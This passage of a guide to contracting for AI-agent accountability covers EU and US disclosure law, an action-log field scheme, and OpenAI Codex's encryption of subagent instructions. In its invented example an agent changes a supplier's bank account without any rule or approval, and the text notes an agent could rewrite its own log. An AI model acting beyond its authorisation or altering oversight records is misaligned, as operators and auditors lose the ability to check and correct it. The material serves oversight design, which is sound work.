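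Article 19(1) requires the system provider, and Article 26(6) the operator, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's information site, the operator's duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way.

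The wholesaler controls the log of its own harness, but not the model company's records of filters and substitute models. Schnurr (2026) observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a system provider typically has no access to logs generated behind a model interface. Neither retention article clearly obliges the model company to keep those records for the wholesaler, so the six-month rule is least likely to preserve the evidence most likely to be missing.

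Schnurr suggests that an agreement between the supplier and the customer could cover whether the supplier generates logs, when it will share relevant ones, and how the customer can access logs held in a cloud service. An operator should also ask for logs to be kept for more than six months, because an annual audit in December could examine a hiring decision made in March.

Article 13 also requires the system provider to supply instructions for use, which many operators would find more useful than the bare right to a log. According to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, these cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and logging mechanisms. Where relevant, they must explain how the operator can collect, store and interpret the logs. If the wholesaler bought a finished recruitment agent instead of building one, the instructions ought to include a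 warning about the kind of gap described earlier, such as a trace that doesn't show where a command's output was cut short.

### Help from suppliers

Article 25 deals with companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. If the wholesaler takes a general-purpose agent from the provider's cloud and sets it to rank applicants, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes, where relevant:

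- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The provider can avoid all of these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator should therefore read the usage policy before planning a high-risk use. If the policy forbids hiring decisions, for example, a clause that cites Article 25(2) may not oblige the provider to do anything to support that use.

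If the wholesaler builds the recruitment agent itself, Article 25(4) applies instead. The system provider and its supplier must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendments added AI models to the list of things supplied. They also made a breach of either paragraph punishable by fines, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

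Article 25(4) has no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr argues for one, except where a supplier's marketing or other conduct shows that it knew of the use and accepted it. An opt-out would protect a company whose search service an agent happens to call. It would also let a model company avoid Article 25(4) by adding a sentence to its terms that forbids high-risk use, provided it did not then promote the model for such uses, for example to recruiters.

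Article 25(5) preserves trade-secret protection in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows. Under Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets" (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A recital guides interpretation but cannot override an article. The reasonable reading is that a provider may negotiate how it protects its secrets under paragraph 4, but cannot use them as a reason to refuse to sign any agreement.

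Agents make this arrangement even harder to apply, because they choose some of their suppliers while they work. The recruitment agent might call a web service to check a qualification, and nobody can sign an agreement with a service that the agent selects halfway through a task. Schnurr recommends that each company contract with its direct suppliers, which would then collect information from their own suppliers. The wholesaler would contract with one supplier instead of a dozen. But, as Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25(4) specifies little about what suppliers further up the chain owe one another.

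Schnurr's paper appeared in June 2026, before the final amendments, in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Large suppliers would benefit from its proposal to confine duties to direct contracts, although the practical case for the proposal does not depend on who paid for it. The paper also suggests letting system providers request more information about components that have more influence on the system's risks, which would favour customers. Under that rule, they could request more about the model that chooses an agent's next step than about most other components.

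### Documents about the model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, whatever the risk class of the systems built on them, and has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Models released under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

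Annex XII sets the minimum contents. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU data and AI law, reproduces the list, which includes:

- the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and its licence
- its release date, and the versions of relevant software
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- how it interacts with outside hardware and software, and what a customer needs to integrate it
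- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the provider curated them

A wholesaler that writes its own harness probably qualifies for these documents, because the Act's definition of a system provider includes a company that develops a system for its own use. A wholesaler that rents a finished agent is only a deployer and has no equivalent claim under Article 53. This distinction makes little practical sense, since both companies have to explain the same payment. An operator that rents its agent should ask for the Annex XII documents by contract. The model provider has already written them, so it would find it hard to justify refusing on grounds of cost.

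The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, provides a standard form for meeting the duty, marking which entries go to companies building on the model and which go only to authorities. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to answering justified requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. A negotiator can use that deadline as a benchmark.

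Article 53 preserves trade secrets, but Annex XII requires providers to describe the model's architecture, which an operator rarely needs. The annex does not require them to disclose their base instructions, the name of the model that answered a particular request, or a record of which filters were triggered. The wholesaler could receive everything the annex requires and still not know why its agent accepted a new bank account number.

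To guard against leaks, Article 78 requires authorities applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code, and to request only what they strictly need. The article gives operators no direct right to information, but it weakens a provider's argument that a document is too sensitive for anyone outside the company to read.

Data-protection law, by contrast, probably already covers the invoice agent, because invoices contain names, email addresses and the bank details of sole traders. When the provider handles these data on the wholesaler's behalf, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract between them. The provider must allow audits and supply the information needed to show that it meets its duties as a data processor. These can show where the data went, who else handled them and how long the provider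 keeps them, but Article 28 does not entitle the wholesaler to an explanation of the agent's choices.

### When somebody sues or asks for an explanation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write the directive's rules into national law.

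Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the wholesaler could not use it to recover the €8,400 bad payment. A tenant could claim if they were hurt because an agent managing their block of flats had disabled a boiler alarm. Once the tenant had presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court could order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as was necessary and proportionate. If the defendant failed to comply, the court would presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.

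Defendants have no general right to refuse disclosure because it would reveal trade secrets. The court must weigh those secrets when it decides how much disclosure to order, and it can impose measures to keep them confidential during and after the case. An operator that built its own agent might be the defendant, and would then need the provider's records to rebut a presumption of defect. The Directive does not give the operator a separate right to obtain those records before anyone sues, so its contract with the provider has to include one.

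Individuals can also ask for explanations without suing over an injury. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. Telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

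The Court also ruled that the company holding the information cannot decide alone whether such an explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case. A national law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

The wholesaler would face this duty if its agent refused credit to the self-employed café owner. The duty might still apply if a clerk approved the refusal. An earlier ruling, *Schufa* (C-634/21), held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* concludes that the rule can apply even where a human has a say in theory.

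The wholesaler owes the café owner the explanation. The judgment does not require a model provider to help, but it shows what kind of help to ask for. The wholesaler needs to know which information the agent used and how the agent used it, in terms the wholesaler can pass on to the café owner, who has no use for model weights.

### The Data Act's steps for a disputed secret

The EU Data Act gives users of connected products, such as vehicles and industrial machines, access to the data those products generate. It does not cover an agent that works only with email and payments, but it is a helpful comparison because it sets out what happens when a manufacturer objects that some of the data are trade secrets. If the wholesaler asked for data from its forklift trucks, the procedure would be as follows.

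1. The manufacturer identifies which data are trade secrets.
2. It agrees proportionate safeguards with the wholesaler, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access rules.
3. If they cannot agree, or the wholesaler breaks the safeguards, the manufacturer may withhold or suspend the secret data.
4. In exceptional cases it may refuse a specific request outright, if it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards.

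Whenever the manufacturer withholds, suspends or refuses, it must give written reasons and notify the competent authority. The wholesaler can challenge the decision before that authority, a dispute-settlement body or a court.

A disclosure clause for agents could use the same order. The provider would have to propose safeguards before refusing, and could refuse only a specific record, not a whole category. The comparison is imperfect because a forklift's data come from the customer's own use of the machine, while a reasoning trace may also reveal how the provider's model works. Anyone copying the wording should also check the current text. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the Data Act and the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect in July 2026.

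### What US federal agencies ask for

The US government, a large customer, has written its own list of what model providers should disclose. The list appears in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), document M-26-04 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. The document instructs federal agencies on buying large language models and implements an executive order requiring that purchased models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

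Every request for bids must ask the vendor for four things:

1. **An acceptable-use policy**, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses.
2. **Model, system or data cards**, which summarise matters such as training, known risks and test scores. The memorandum notes that vendors rarely produce all three.
3. **Resources for users**, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. **A way to send feedback** about outputs that violate the two principles. A general inbox is enough.

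These are modest requests, and a vendor may already publish most of the answers. An agency that needs more, for instance because the public will use the model directly, can move to an enhanced tier, which has four parts.

- **Training and configuration.** The agency can ask about work that affects factual accuracy, system prompts that guide the model's answers, the types of output that filters restrict, and the use of adversarial testing. It can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators.
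- **Evaluations.** These include bias tests with their methods, and scores for accuracy, honesty and helpfulness.
- **Customer controls.** Examples are custom instructions, tools for comparing outputs, and features that make a model cite its sources.
- **Changes by a reseller.** A vendor that did not develop the model can be asked to disclose the filters, prompts or further training it has added.

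The enhanced tier is a useful precedent for a private operator because it includes system prompts and types of filter among the things a customer may reasonably ask about. The section on resellers would help a wholesaler that bought its agent from an accounting-software company rather than from the model's provider. Vought warns that what a reseller can supply depends partly on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

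The memorandum also advises agencies to seek enough information to assess how a vendor manages risk but, where practicable, not to compel vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". A private operator that does not ask for the weights is therefore giving up nothing that a federal agency would normally require.

M-26-04 does not require run-time logs. An agency could collect every item in both tiers and still have no record of which tools an agent called or which model answered a given request, and no promise of help after an incident. Under M-26-04, additional requests should also focus on the two principles, truthfulness and political neutrality. These concern what a model writes, so an agent could satisfy both and still pay a fraudster. For changes after purchase, a footnote recommends only that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when the vendor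 adds features or components.

The rules do not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI or national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply them to those systems where practicable. They also do not bind agencies that obtain a model under a free, open-source licence, but those agencies should carry out their own checks. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a two-year contract signed in December 2026 would outlast it. An operator that wants to use the list should therefore copy it into the contract instead of citing the memorandum.

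It also says that agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The wholesaler could usefully copy this by making part of the annual fee it pays due only after it has received the agreed documents.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish a report with each new model. The report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, its release date and the types of output it produces. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers report critical safety incidents to a state office, so an operator may not learn about an incident that affected the model it uses.

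New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report incidents to the state. Operators can read what developers publish under both laws, but neither law entitles them to a log of their own agents' actions.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to what an operator needs. It required the developer of a high-risk system to tell its business customers about the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, the type of data used to train it, and how it was evaluated. The developer also had to supply the documents customers needed for an impact assessment. It could withhold trade secrets. "High-risk" again meant systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, so ordinary invoice processing would not qualify. The legislature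 postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026. An operator that wants these disclosures should list them in the contract, because if the contract only cited the statute, an amendment could change what the developer had to disclose.

Federal policy adds to the uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order he asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order could not cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule made under one, or a court judgment, so a drafter relying on a state law should check for all three before signing. Even if a state law were pre-empted, a provider could normally still promise the same documents in a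 contract.

### What each rule gives the operator

| Rule | What the operator gets | Treatment of secrets | Does it cover the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | A system able to keep logs; system provider and operator each keep those they control for at least six months | No right to the model company's own logs | No. High-risk systems only, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
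| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use, including how to collect and read the logs | Does not require weights or source code | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Documents, technical access and other help, if the operator is also the system provider | Protected, but not a reason to refuse any agreement under paragraph 4 | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Documentation of the model | Trade secrets protected | Probably, if the operator built the agent; not if it rents a finished one |
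| AI Act, Article 78 | Nothing directly | Authorities must keep what they receive confidential | Only if an authority asks for information |
| GDPR, Article 28 | Information and audits about the handling of personal data | Limited to the provider's duties as a processor | Yes, where the provider processes personal data for the operator |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Nothing directly; the operator may owe a person an explanation | An authority or court weighs disputed secrets | Only for significant automated decisions about individuals |
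| Product Liability Directive | Nothing before a claim; a court can order disclosure during one | Court can impose confidentiality measures | Only if an individual suffers harm that the Directive covers |
| Data Act | Data from connected products | Safeguards first, refusal only in exceptional cases | No, but a useful model for a contract |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | Four basic items and an optional enhanced tier, for federal agencies | Advises against demanding weights | No, unless a federal agency buys the model |
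| California and New York frontier laws | Public documents about the largest models | Developers may redact | Only as background on the model |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Documents for an impact assessment | Developer may withhold trade secrets | No. High-risk decisions about people only |

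## Specify the log of actions

Few operators have a legal right to a record of what their agents did, so the contract has to define that record. An action log lists an agent's inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and errors in chronological order. A drafter should name each field, because a provider that promises "appropriate logging" could comply by supplying a list of times and usage counts.

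An auditor who has never used the wholesaler's agent should be able to work out how it came to change the packaging supplier's bank details and pay out €8,400, using only the log, the invoice archive and the bank statement.

### The fields and who can fill them

| Field | What it should contain | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent identifiers | An identifier for the run and, for a subagent, the identifier of the run that started it | Whoever runs the harness |
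| Event identifier and time | A unique identifier and the time in a single time zone | Whoever runs the harness; the tool's owner has a second record |
| Model | The model requested, and the exact name and version of the one that answered | Operator for the request; only the provider knows which model answered |
| Harness and agent version | The harness's release number and the version of the operator's own instructions | Operator, unless the harness runs in the provider's cloud |
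| Base instructions | A version number or hash for the provider's own instructions | Provider only |
| Source of the task | The person or system that started the run, and the person who answers for it | Operator |
| Permissions in force | What the agent could do at that moment, and the rule that covered the action | Operator |
| Input | The text, or a reference to a stored copy | Operator for its own documents; provider for tools it hosts, such as web search |
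| Tool call | Tool name, parameters and call identifier | Operator for tools on its own systems; otherwise whoever runs the harness |
| Result | What the tool returned, and whether anything cut it short | The same party as for the tool call |
| Approval or refusal | The decision, who or what made it, when, and for which call | Whoever runs the approval step, usually the operator |
| Error | The failed call, the type of error and any retries | Each party for its own systems |
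| Filter or model switch | Whether a filter fired, its category, and any substitute model | Provider only |

The call identifier lets an auditor match entries across systems. If the wholesaler's payment tool includes the identifier in the payment reference, the auditor can find the same payment in the harness log, the payment server's log and the bank statement. Timestamps are less reliable for this because the clocks on different machines drift apart and an agent can make several calls in a second.

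The log should record the permissions the agent had at the time of each action. If a fraud involves an agent with access to the supplier register, for example, an administrator will probably remove that access on the day the fraud is discovered. An auditor who looks only at the current settings would then wrongly conclude that the agent had got around a restriction.

The log should also keep failed attempts. Suppose the bank accepts the order for €8,400 but its confirmation arrives too late, so the agent orders the payment again. The bank pays out €16,800, but a log that keeps only successful calls shows one payment. Under the draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, error records include the failed operation, retry attempts, fallbacks and recovery steps, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association.

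The log needs little information that only the provider has, and the provider can supply it without revealing how its system works. For the base instructions, a hash would be enough. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. If Tuesday's hash differs from Monday's, the wholesaler knows, without reading either version, that the provider changed its instructions overnight.

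A blank in one of these fields could mean either that no filter fired or that the provider doesn't report filters, so the contract should require one of three values: yes, no or not reported.

An operator can record much of the rest without the provider's help if the agent's calls pass through a system the operator controls. Kainan and Hershman describe three ways to capture a run: the recording software can subscribe to events that the harness emits, read the harness's transcript, or act as a proxy, a relay that records whatever passes through it. A proxy needs no support from the harness, but it misses any call that takes another route. Even if the agent runs in the provider's cloud, the operator can put a proxy in front of its own tools. Whatever the method, the agent's tools must not be able to reach the log, or the agent could rewrite it.

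### What the published schemes require

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its basic record, the span, covers one operation, such as a tool call, and links to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the exact model that generated the response. An auditor can detect a substitute model by comparing the last two. The field for the provider's name is less reliable, because a hosting platform may pass requests to another company's model.

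The default settings leave out much of what an auditor needs. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool-call span should include the tool's name and the call identifier, but developers have to opt in to recording arguments and results. They also have to opt in to recording instructions, user messages and model outputs, because these are often large and sensitive. An auditor with a default trace would see that the agent called `update_supplier` and then `pay_invoice`, but not the supplier, account or amount. That trace would satisfy a clause that requires only "OpenTelemetry-compatible logs".

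The conventions also let software shorten messages before recording them, so a contract should require a marker wherever this happens. Monitoring software often saves money by keeping only a sample of its spans, which is sensible for finding slow programs but could discard the one run that the auditor needs. The contract should therefore prohibit sampling, at least for runs that can change something.

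OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Existing recording software is supposed to keep using the older version by default, so two systems in one company may use different names for the same field. The contract should therefore specify which version of the conventions to use.

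OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, focuses more on who approved an action. Version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard, as Kainan and Hershman quote it, requires audit logs to capture "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes" for security-critical actions that an AI system takes proactively. In *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, RicoKomenda (2026) gathered the draft standard's logging requirements into one chapter. These requirements covered the exact identifier of a hosted model, the agent's identity and scope, its authorisation decisions, and any use of a kill switch. An earlier draft, preserved in a partly translated Japanese edition, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, also included the version of the system prompt and the outcome of safety filters. Like OpenTelemetry,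 it left out the text of prompts and responses by default.

ISO/IEC 24970 is broader and less precise. It calls for log entries during ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. According to VDE, these entries include time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft imposes no fixed format, although an annex offers a sample data model. The table of contents of the German edition, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), separates required from recommended information and lists different access rules for third parties, AI users and AI providers. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is intended to give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance with the AI Act's logging rules. A negotiator can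 cite ISO/IEC 24970 in support of logging errors and human interventions, but still has to write the list of fields.

Kainan and Hershman's format is the most specific about agents. A session log must contain a session identifier, the harness's name and version, and at least one event with its own identifier, type and time. Each finished tool call produces one event with the arguments and another with the result, both with the same call identifier. However, the parent session and the language model are optional, so a log that omits the model can still conform. The sample logs are illustrations, and the paper does not report the system in operation.

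The format also has an exception that lets a record of a customer-service case omit the session log if the log contains another company's product secrets. The operator would then have a signed statement that the case was closed, but no account of how the agent closed it.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | OWASP | Kainan and Hershman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | When available | Session context required | Required |
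| Model that answered | Recommended | Exact identifier, in the June 2026 draft | Optional |
| Parameters of a tool call | Opt-in | Required for security-critical actions | Included in the tool event |
| Error or outcome | Error type required if the operation fails | Decision outcome required | Overall result required |
| Person responsible | No field | Approver required for security-critical actions | Owner required, reviewer optional |

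All four schemes, including the ISO draft, cover identifiers, times and some record of errors or outcomes. They differ most on the content of tool calls and on who gave permission, the details that matter most in a payment dispute. The safest clause therefore lists the fields itself, marks each one as required, and uses OpenTelemetry's names where they exist.

### Why a full trace may not show permission

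A trace can show every step an agent took to change a supplier's bank details without showing whether it had permission to do so. The article *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, by the software company TinyFish, points out that OpenTelemetry has no field for whether a policy permitted a tool call, whether a person approved it, or whether it fell within a stated scope. The article argues that OpenTelemetry's conventions suit developers looking for bugs, who seldom need this information.

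An agent identifier doesn't fill the gap, because it shows which software ran but not who put it to work. The identifier may also be unreliable, because a server that doesn't check who is calling logs whatever agent name the caller sends. TinyFish cites a security scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers, the remote tool servers described earlier, which found that none had authentication.

The operator therefore needs to log the authorisation for each action as well as the action itself. The entry should identify the person or rule that permitted the action, the version of the rule, its limits and the call it covered. Suppose a clerk approves a payment of €12,000 and the agent then sends the order with a different account number. An entry that reads "approved, 10:02" appears to cover the altered order. If the approval includes a hash of the exact parameters, the auditor can see that the order sent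 differs from the one the clerk approved.

The log also needs to distinguish between kinds of approval. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. An optional mode sends approval requests to another agent, which can approve low-risk actions on its own, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. If the log records only "approved", a reader can't tell whether a clerk approved that particular payment, a clerk gave general permission earlier in the session, or software made the decision.

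Kainan and Hershman require each record to name an accountable owner, and a company can block a code change if its record lacks a reviewer. But in their example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. That may be acceptable for a small software change, but companies usually want a second person to check a large payment, so a payment log should show two different names.

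Even a good record of authority does not prevent an unauthorised payment. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that an approach based only on dashboards prevented 27.1% of violations. The paper proposes a rival enforcement system, so its comparison may understate how well dashboards work. It is still plausible that dashboards alone prevent few violations, because the bank may have sent the money before anyone sees the payment on a dashboard. The wholesaler's payment tool could check for a valid authority record before it contacts the bank, and log a refusal if it finds none.

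### An entry for the changed bank account

The following entry shows how the wholesaler might log the change made to the supplier register just before the payment. All values are invented. The register tool runs on the wholesaler's own server.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run; parent | AP-0217; none |
| Event; time | 41; 3 November 2026, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Model requested; model that answered | Model A; Model A, version of 15 September 2026 |
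| Harness; agent configuration | 4.8.1; accounts agent 3.2 |
| Provider's base instructions | Hash beginning 7c3a |
| Started by; owner | Mailbox rule for new invoices; finance director |
| Permission in force | Read and write access to the supplier register |
| Rule covering the action | None recorded |
| Input | Invoice 88120, stored in the invoice archive; result of subagent run AP-0217-1 |
| Tool call | `update_supplier`, call 7f31: supplier 1183, bank account ending 4471 changed to account ending 9026 |
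| Approval | Not requested |
| Result | Success; register now at version 13 |
| Error | None |
| Filter; model switch | Not reported; no |

The agent had technical access to the register, but no rule covered changes to bank details and nobody approved this one. The next entry, for the payment, would list the director's rule about amounts below €10,000 as the authority. Many traces would show two successful tool calls without indicating that a rule authorised only the second.

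The auditor can follow the reference to the subagent's run. The result of that run would show what the subagent concluded about the new account, but not necessarily what the main agent had asked it to check.

### Storage

An entry like this fits within 2 kilobytes. Consider a larger company whose agent does 2,000 runs a day, with 60 events in each:

2,000 × 60 × 2 kilobytes = 240,000 kilobytes, or 240 megabytes a day

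Over six months (183 days), that comes to about 44 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The wholesaler, with perhaps 400 invoices a month, would need less than 300 megabytes for the same period. A provider can't reasonably refuse a basic log because of the storage it needs, although securing the log and paying people to review it will cost more.

At each step the harness sends the whole history back to the model, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages contains that history. If every event included it, a run would take up 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 3,660 kilobytes instead of 120. The larger company would then collect about 7.3 gigabytes a day and 1.3 terabytes in six months. It can avoid this by storing each message once and referring to it by its hash.

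For scanned documents, too, the log needs only a reference. A 200-kilobyte invoice is larger than all 60 log entries for its run, and the company has to keep its invoices anyway.

### Personal data, passwords and staff

Privacy is a more serious concern than storage. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a three-day workshop with 30 experts in Valencia. Like Shi and DiFranzo, they warn that the records that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance, though this is expert judgement rather than a measured effect.

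A log of tool results can record passwords by accident, such as when an agent searching the mailbox for an invoice opens a message that contains one. The earlier OWASP draft required software to mask personal data, credentials and proprietary information before writing an entry. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes another system that removes personal data inside the OpenTelemetry collector, a program that gathers entries and passes them on for storage. Automatic masking will miss some secrets, so keeping credentials away from the agent is safer. For example, the wholesaler's payment tool can log the agent's request and only then add the bank password itself.

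Too much redaction destroys evidence. If the log hides bank account numbers completely, the auditor cannot see that the agent changed one, so the sample entry keeps the last four digits. The wholesaler could add a hash of the full number, so that an investigator who learns the fraudster's account number from the bank can check it against the log.

An ordinary hash gives bank account numbers little protection. A German account number has up to ten digits after the bank code, so there are at most ten billion possibilities at any one bank. A computer that tries a billion numbers a second would find the right one within ten seconds. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, provided the wholesaler stores the key separately from the log. The hash is still personal data under the GDPR if the wholesaler can link it to a sole trader.

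For large or sensitive texts, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the log. A support engineer can then read the sequence of calls without having access to the invoices.

The log also records what employees do. From the approval entries, a manager could calculate how long each clerk spent on each payment and how many payments each one refused. Companies do find other uses for such data. Besides its security work, OpenAI uses its Codex logs to track how internal adoption is changing and which tools are in use. Tracking adoption is fairly harmless, but ranking clerks by speed is not, and it could make the system high-risk under EU law. The wholesaler should state in writing what it will use the log for and identify clerks by staff number instead of name in the everyday view. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's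 agreement before introducing a system that can monitor staff.

Data-protection law also limits how long an operator can keep the log. The GDPR requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, and a sole trader can ask the wholesaler to erase theirs. The wholesaler may refuse for data that it is legally required to keep or needs for a legal claim. To rely on those exceptions, it has to know which entries they cover, and they are unlikely to justify keeping every entry in case something happens.

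Jenkins and colleagues suggest different retention rules for routine data and for evidence that a regulator may need. The wholesaler might keep the full text of inputs and results for six months, to give an unpaid supplier time to complain, and the shorter entries for two years, to cover the annual audit. These periods are a judgement, and any statutory minimum overrides them. After an incident, both the operator and the provider should stop deleting records of the affected runs.

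Kainan and Hershman note that their signed record keeps its information even if someone later deletes the underlying log. If a copy of the deleted text survives elsewhere, such as an invoice on the supplier's own computer, the hash in the record can confirm that it matches the original. The hash cannot restore a text that nobody kept. Their record identifies the owner and reviewers by login or email address, so the part that lasts longest contains personal data too. A job title or staff number would serve the auditor nearly as well, as long as the company can still find the person behind it.

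According to VDE, the ISO draft would allow third parties access to the log only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store it securely and eventually delete it. The wholesaler can set the same conditions for its auditor, and for the provider when an engineer asks for a copy to investigate a fault.

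## Decide how much of the agent's reasoning and delegated instructions to disclose

The wholesaler's log entry for the changed bank account refers to the subagent that assessed the change as apparently genuine. To judge that conclusion, an auditor needs the delegation message, which is the instruction the main agent sent to the subagent. If the message was "confirm that this account number has a valid format", the subagent did its job but the main agent requested the wrong check, and the wholesaler would rewrite the main agent's instructions. If it was "find out whether this supplier has really changed banks", the subagent failed, and the wholesaler might give it a way to contact suppliers.

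Until June 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex could look up such messages in files on their own computers. OpenAI then began to encrypt them.

### How Codex's instructions became unreadable

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's public code to encrypt three types of message between agents. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) lists them as the message that creates a subagent and gives it a task, later messages between the two agents, and follow-up tasks. A July article, *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), explains the five steps of the hand-off.

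1. The main agent's model, running on OpenAI's servers, writes a task for a subagent.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the task and sends the ciphertext to the copy of Codex on the user's computer.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext in its local history. It has no key to decrypt it.
4. To start the subagent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI.
5. The server decrypts it and passes the readable task to the subagent's model.

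Before the change, a user who opened the history might have found "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Afterwards, the field for readable text was empty and another field held the encrypted message. OpenAI can still read the message, but the user can't, even though it is stored on their computer.

The subagent's commands, their output, the files it changed and its final result all stayed readable. Codex had already hidden some information before this. The AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products hosted at MIT, had recorded Codex's traces as visible but summarised. The model's reasoning was also encrypted when it reached the user's computer.

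A Codex release of 14 July made encrypted messages between agents compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger versions of OpenAI's model at the time. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that switching encryption off in Codex's settings had no effect on them. Only Luna, the smallest and weakest version, kept readable messages, so a company that wanted readable instructions from a GPT-5.6 model had to use it. For a while OpenAI also forced encryption on users of the older GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that the company apparently reversed this. Several developers also reported hand-offs that failed because decryption did not work, sometimes when both agents used the same model.

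Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, objected on 13 June in *Regression* (issue 28058), a report on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. He described the change as a fault that removed a "readable task audit trail". Users could no longer see in their own history what the main agent had told a subagent to do. Pareekh Jain, a consultant whom Vaughan quotes, said developers could not tell whether a failure came from the delegation, the coordination between agents or the model's reasoning.

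### What OpenAI left unexplained

OpenAI gave no reason for the change when it published the code. It reportedly told the technology magazine InfoWorld that the protocol "remains under development". On 27 July, Vaughan (2026) found issue 28058 still open, without an official reply. OpenAI had also not disclosed whether its Compliance Platform kept readable copies for business customers, a question any large customer could ask its account manager.

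Outsiders have proposed two main explanations. The first is that OpenAI wants to stop rivals from distilling its models. The Decoder points out that messages between agents could help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one, but it doesn't measure the effect. The second is privacy, since OpenAI already encrypts reasoning for customers whose data it does not store.

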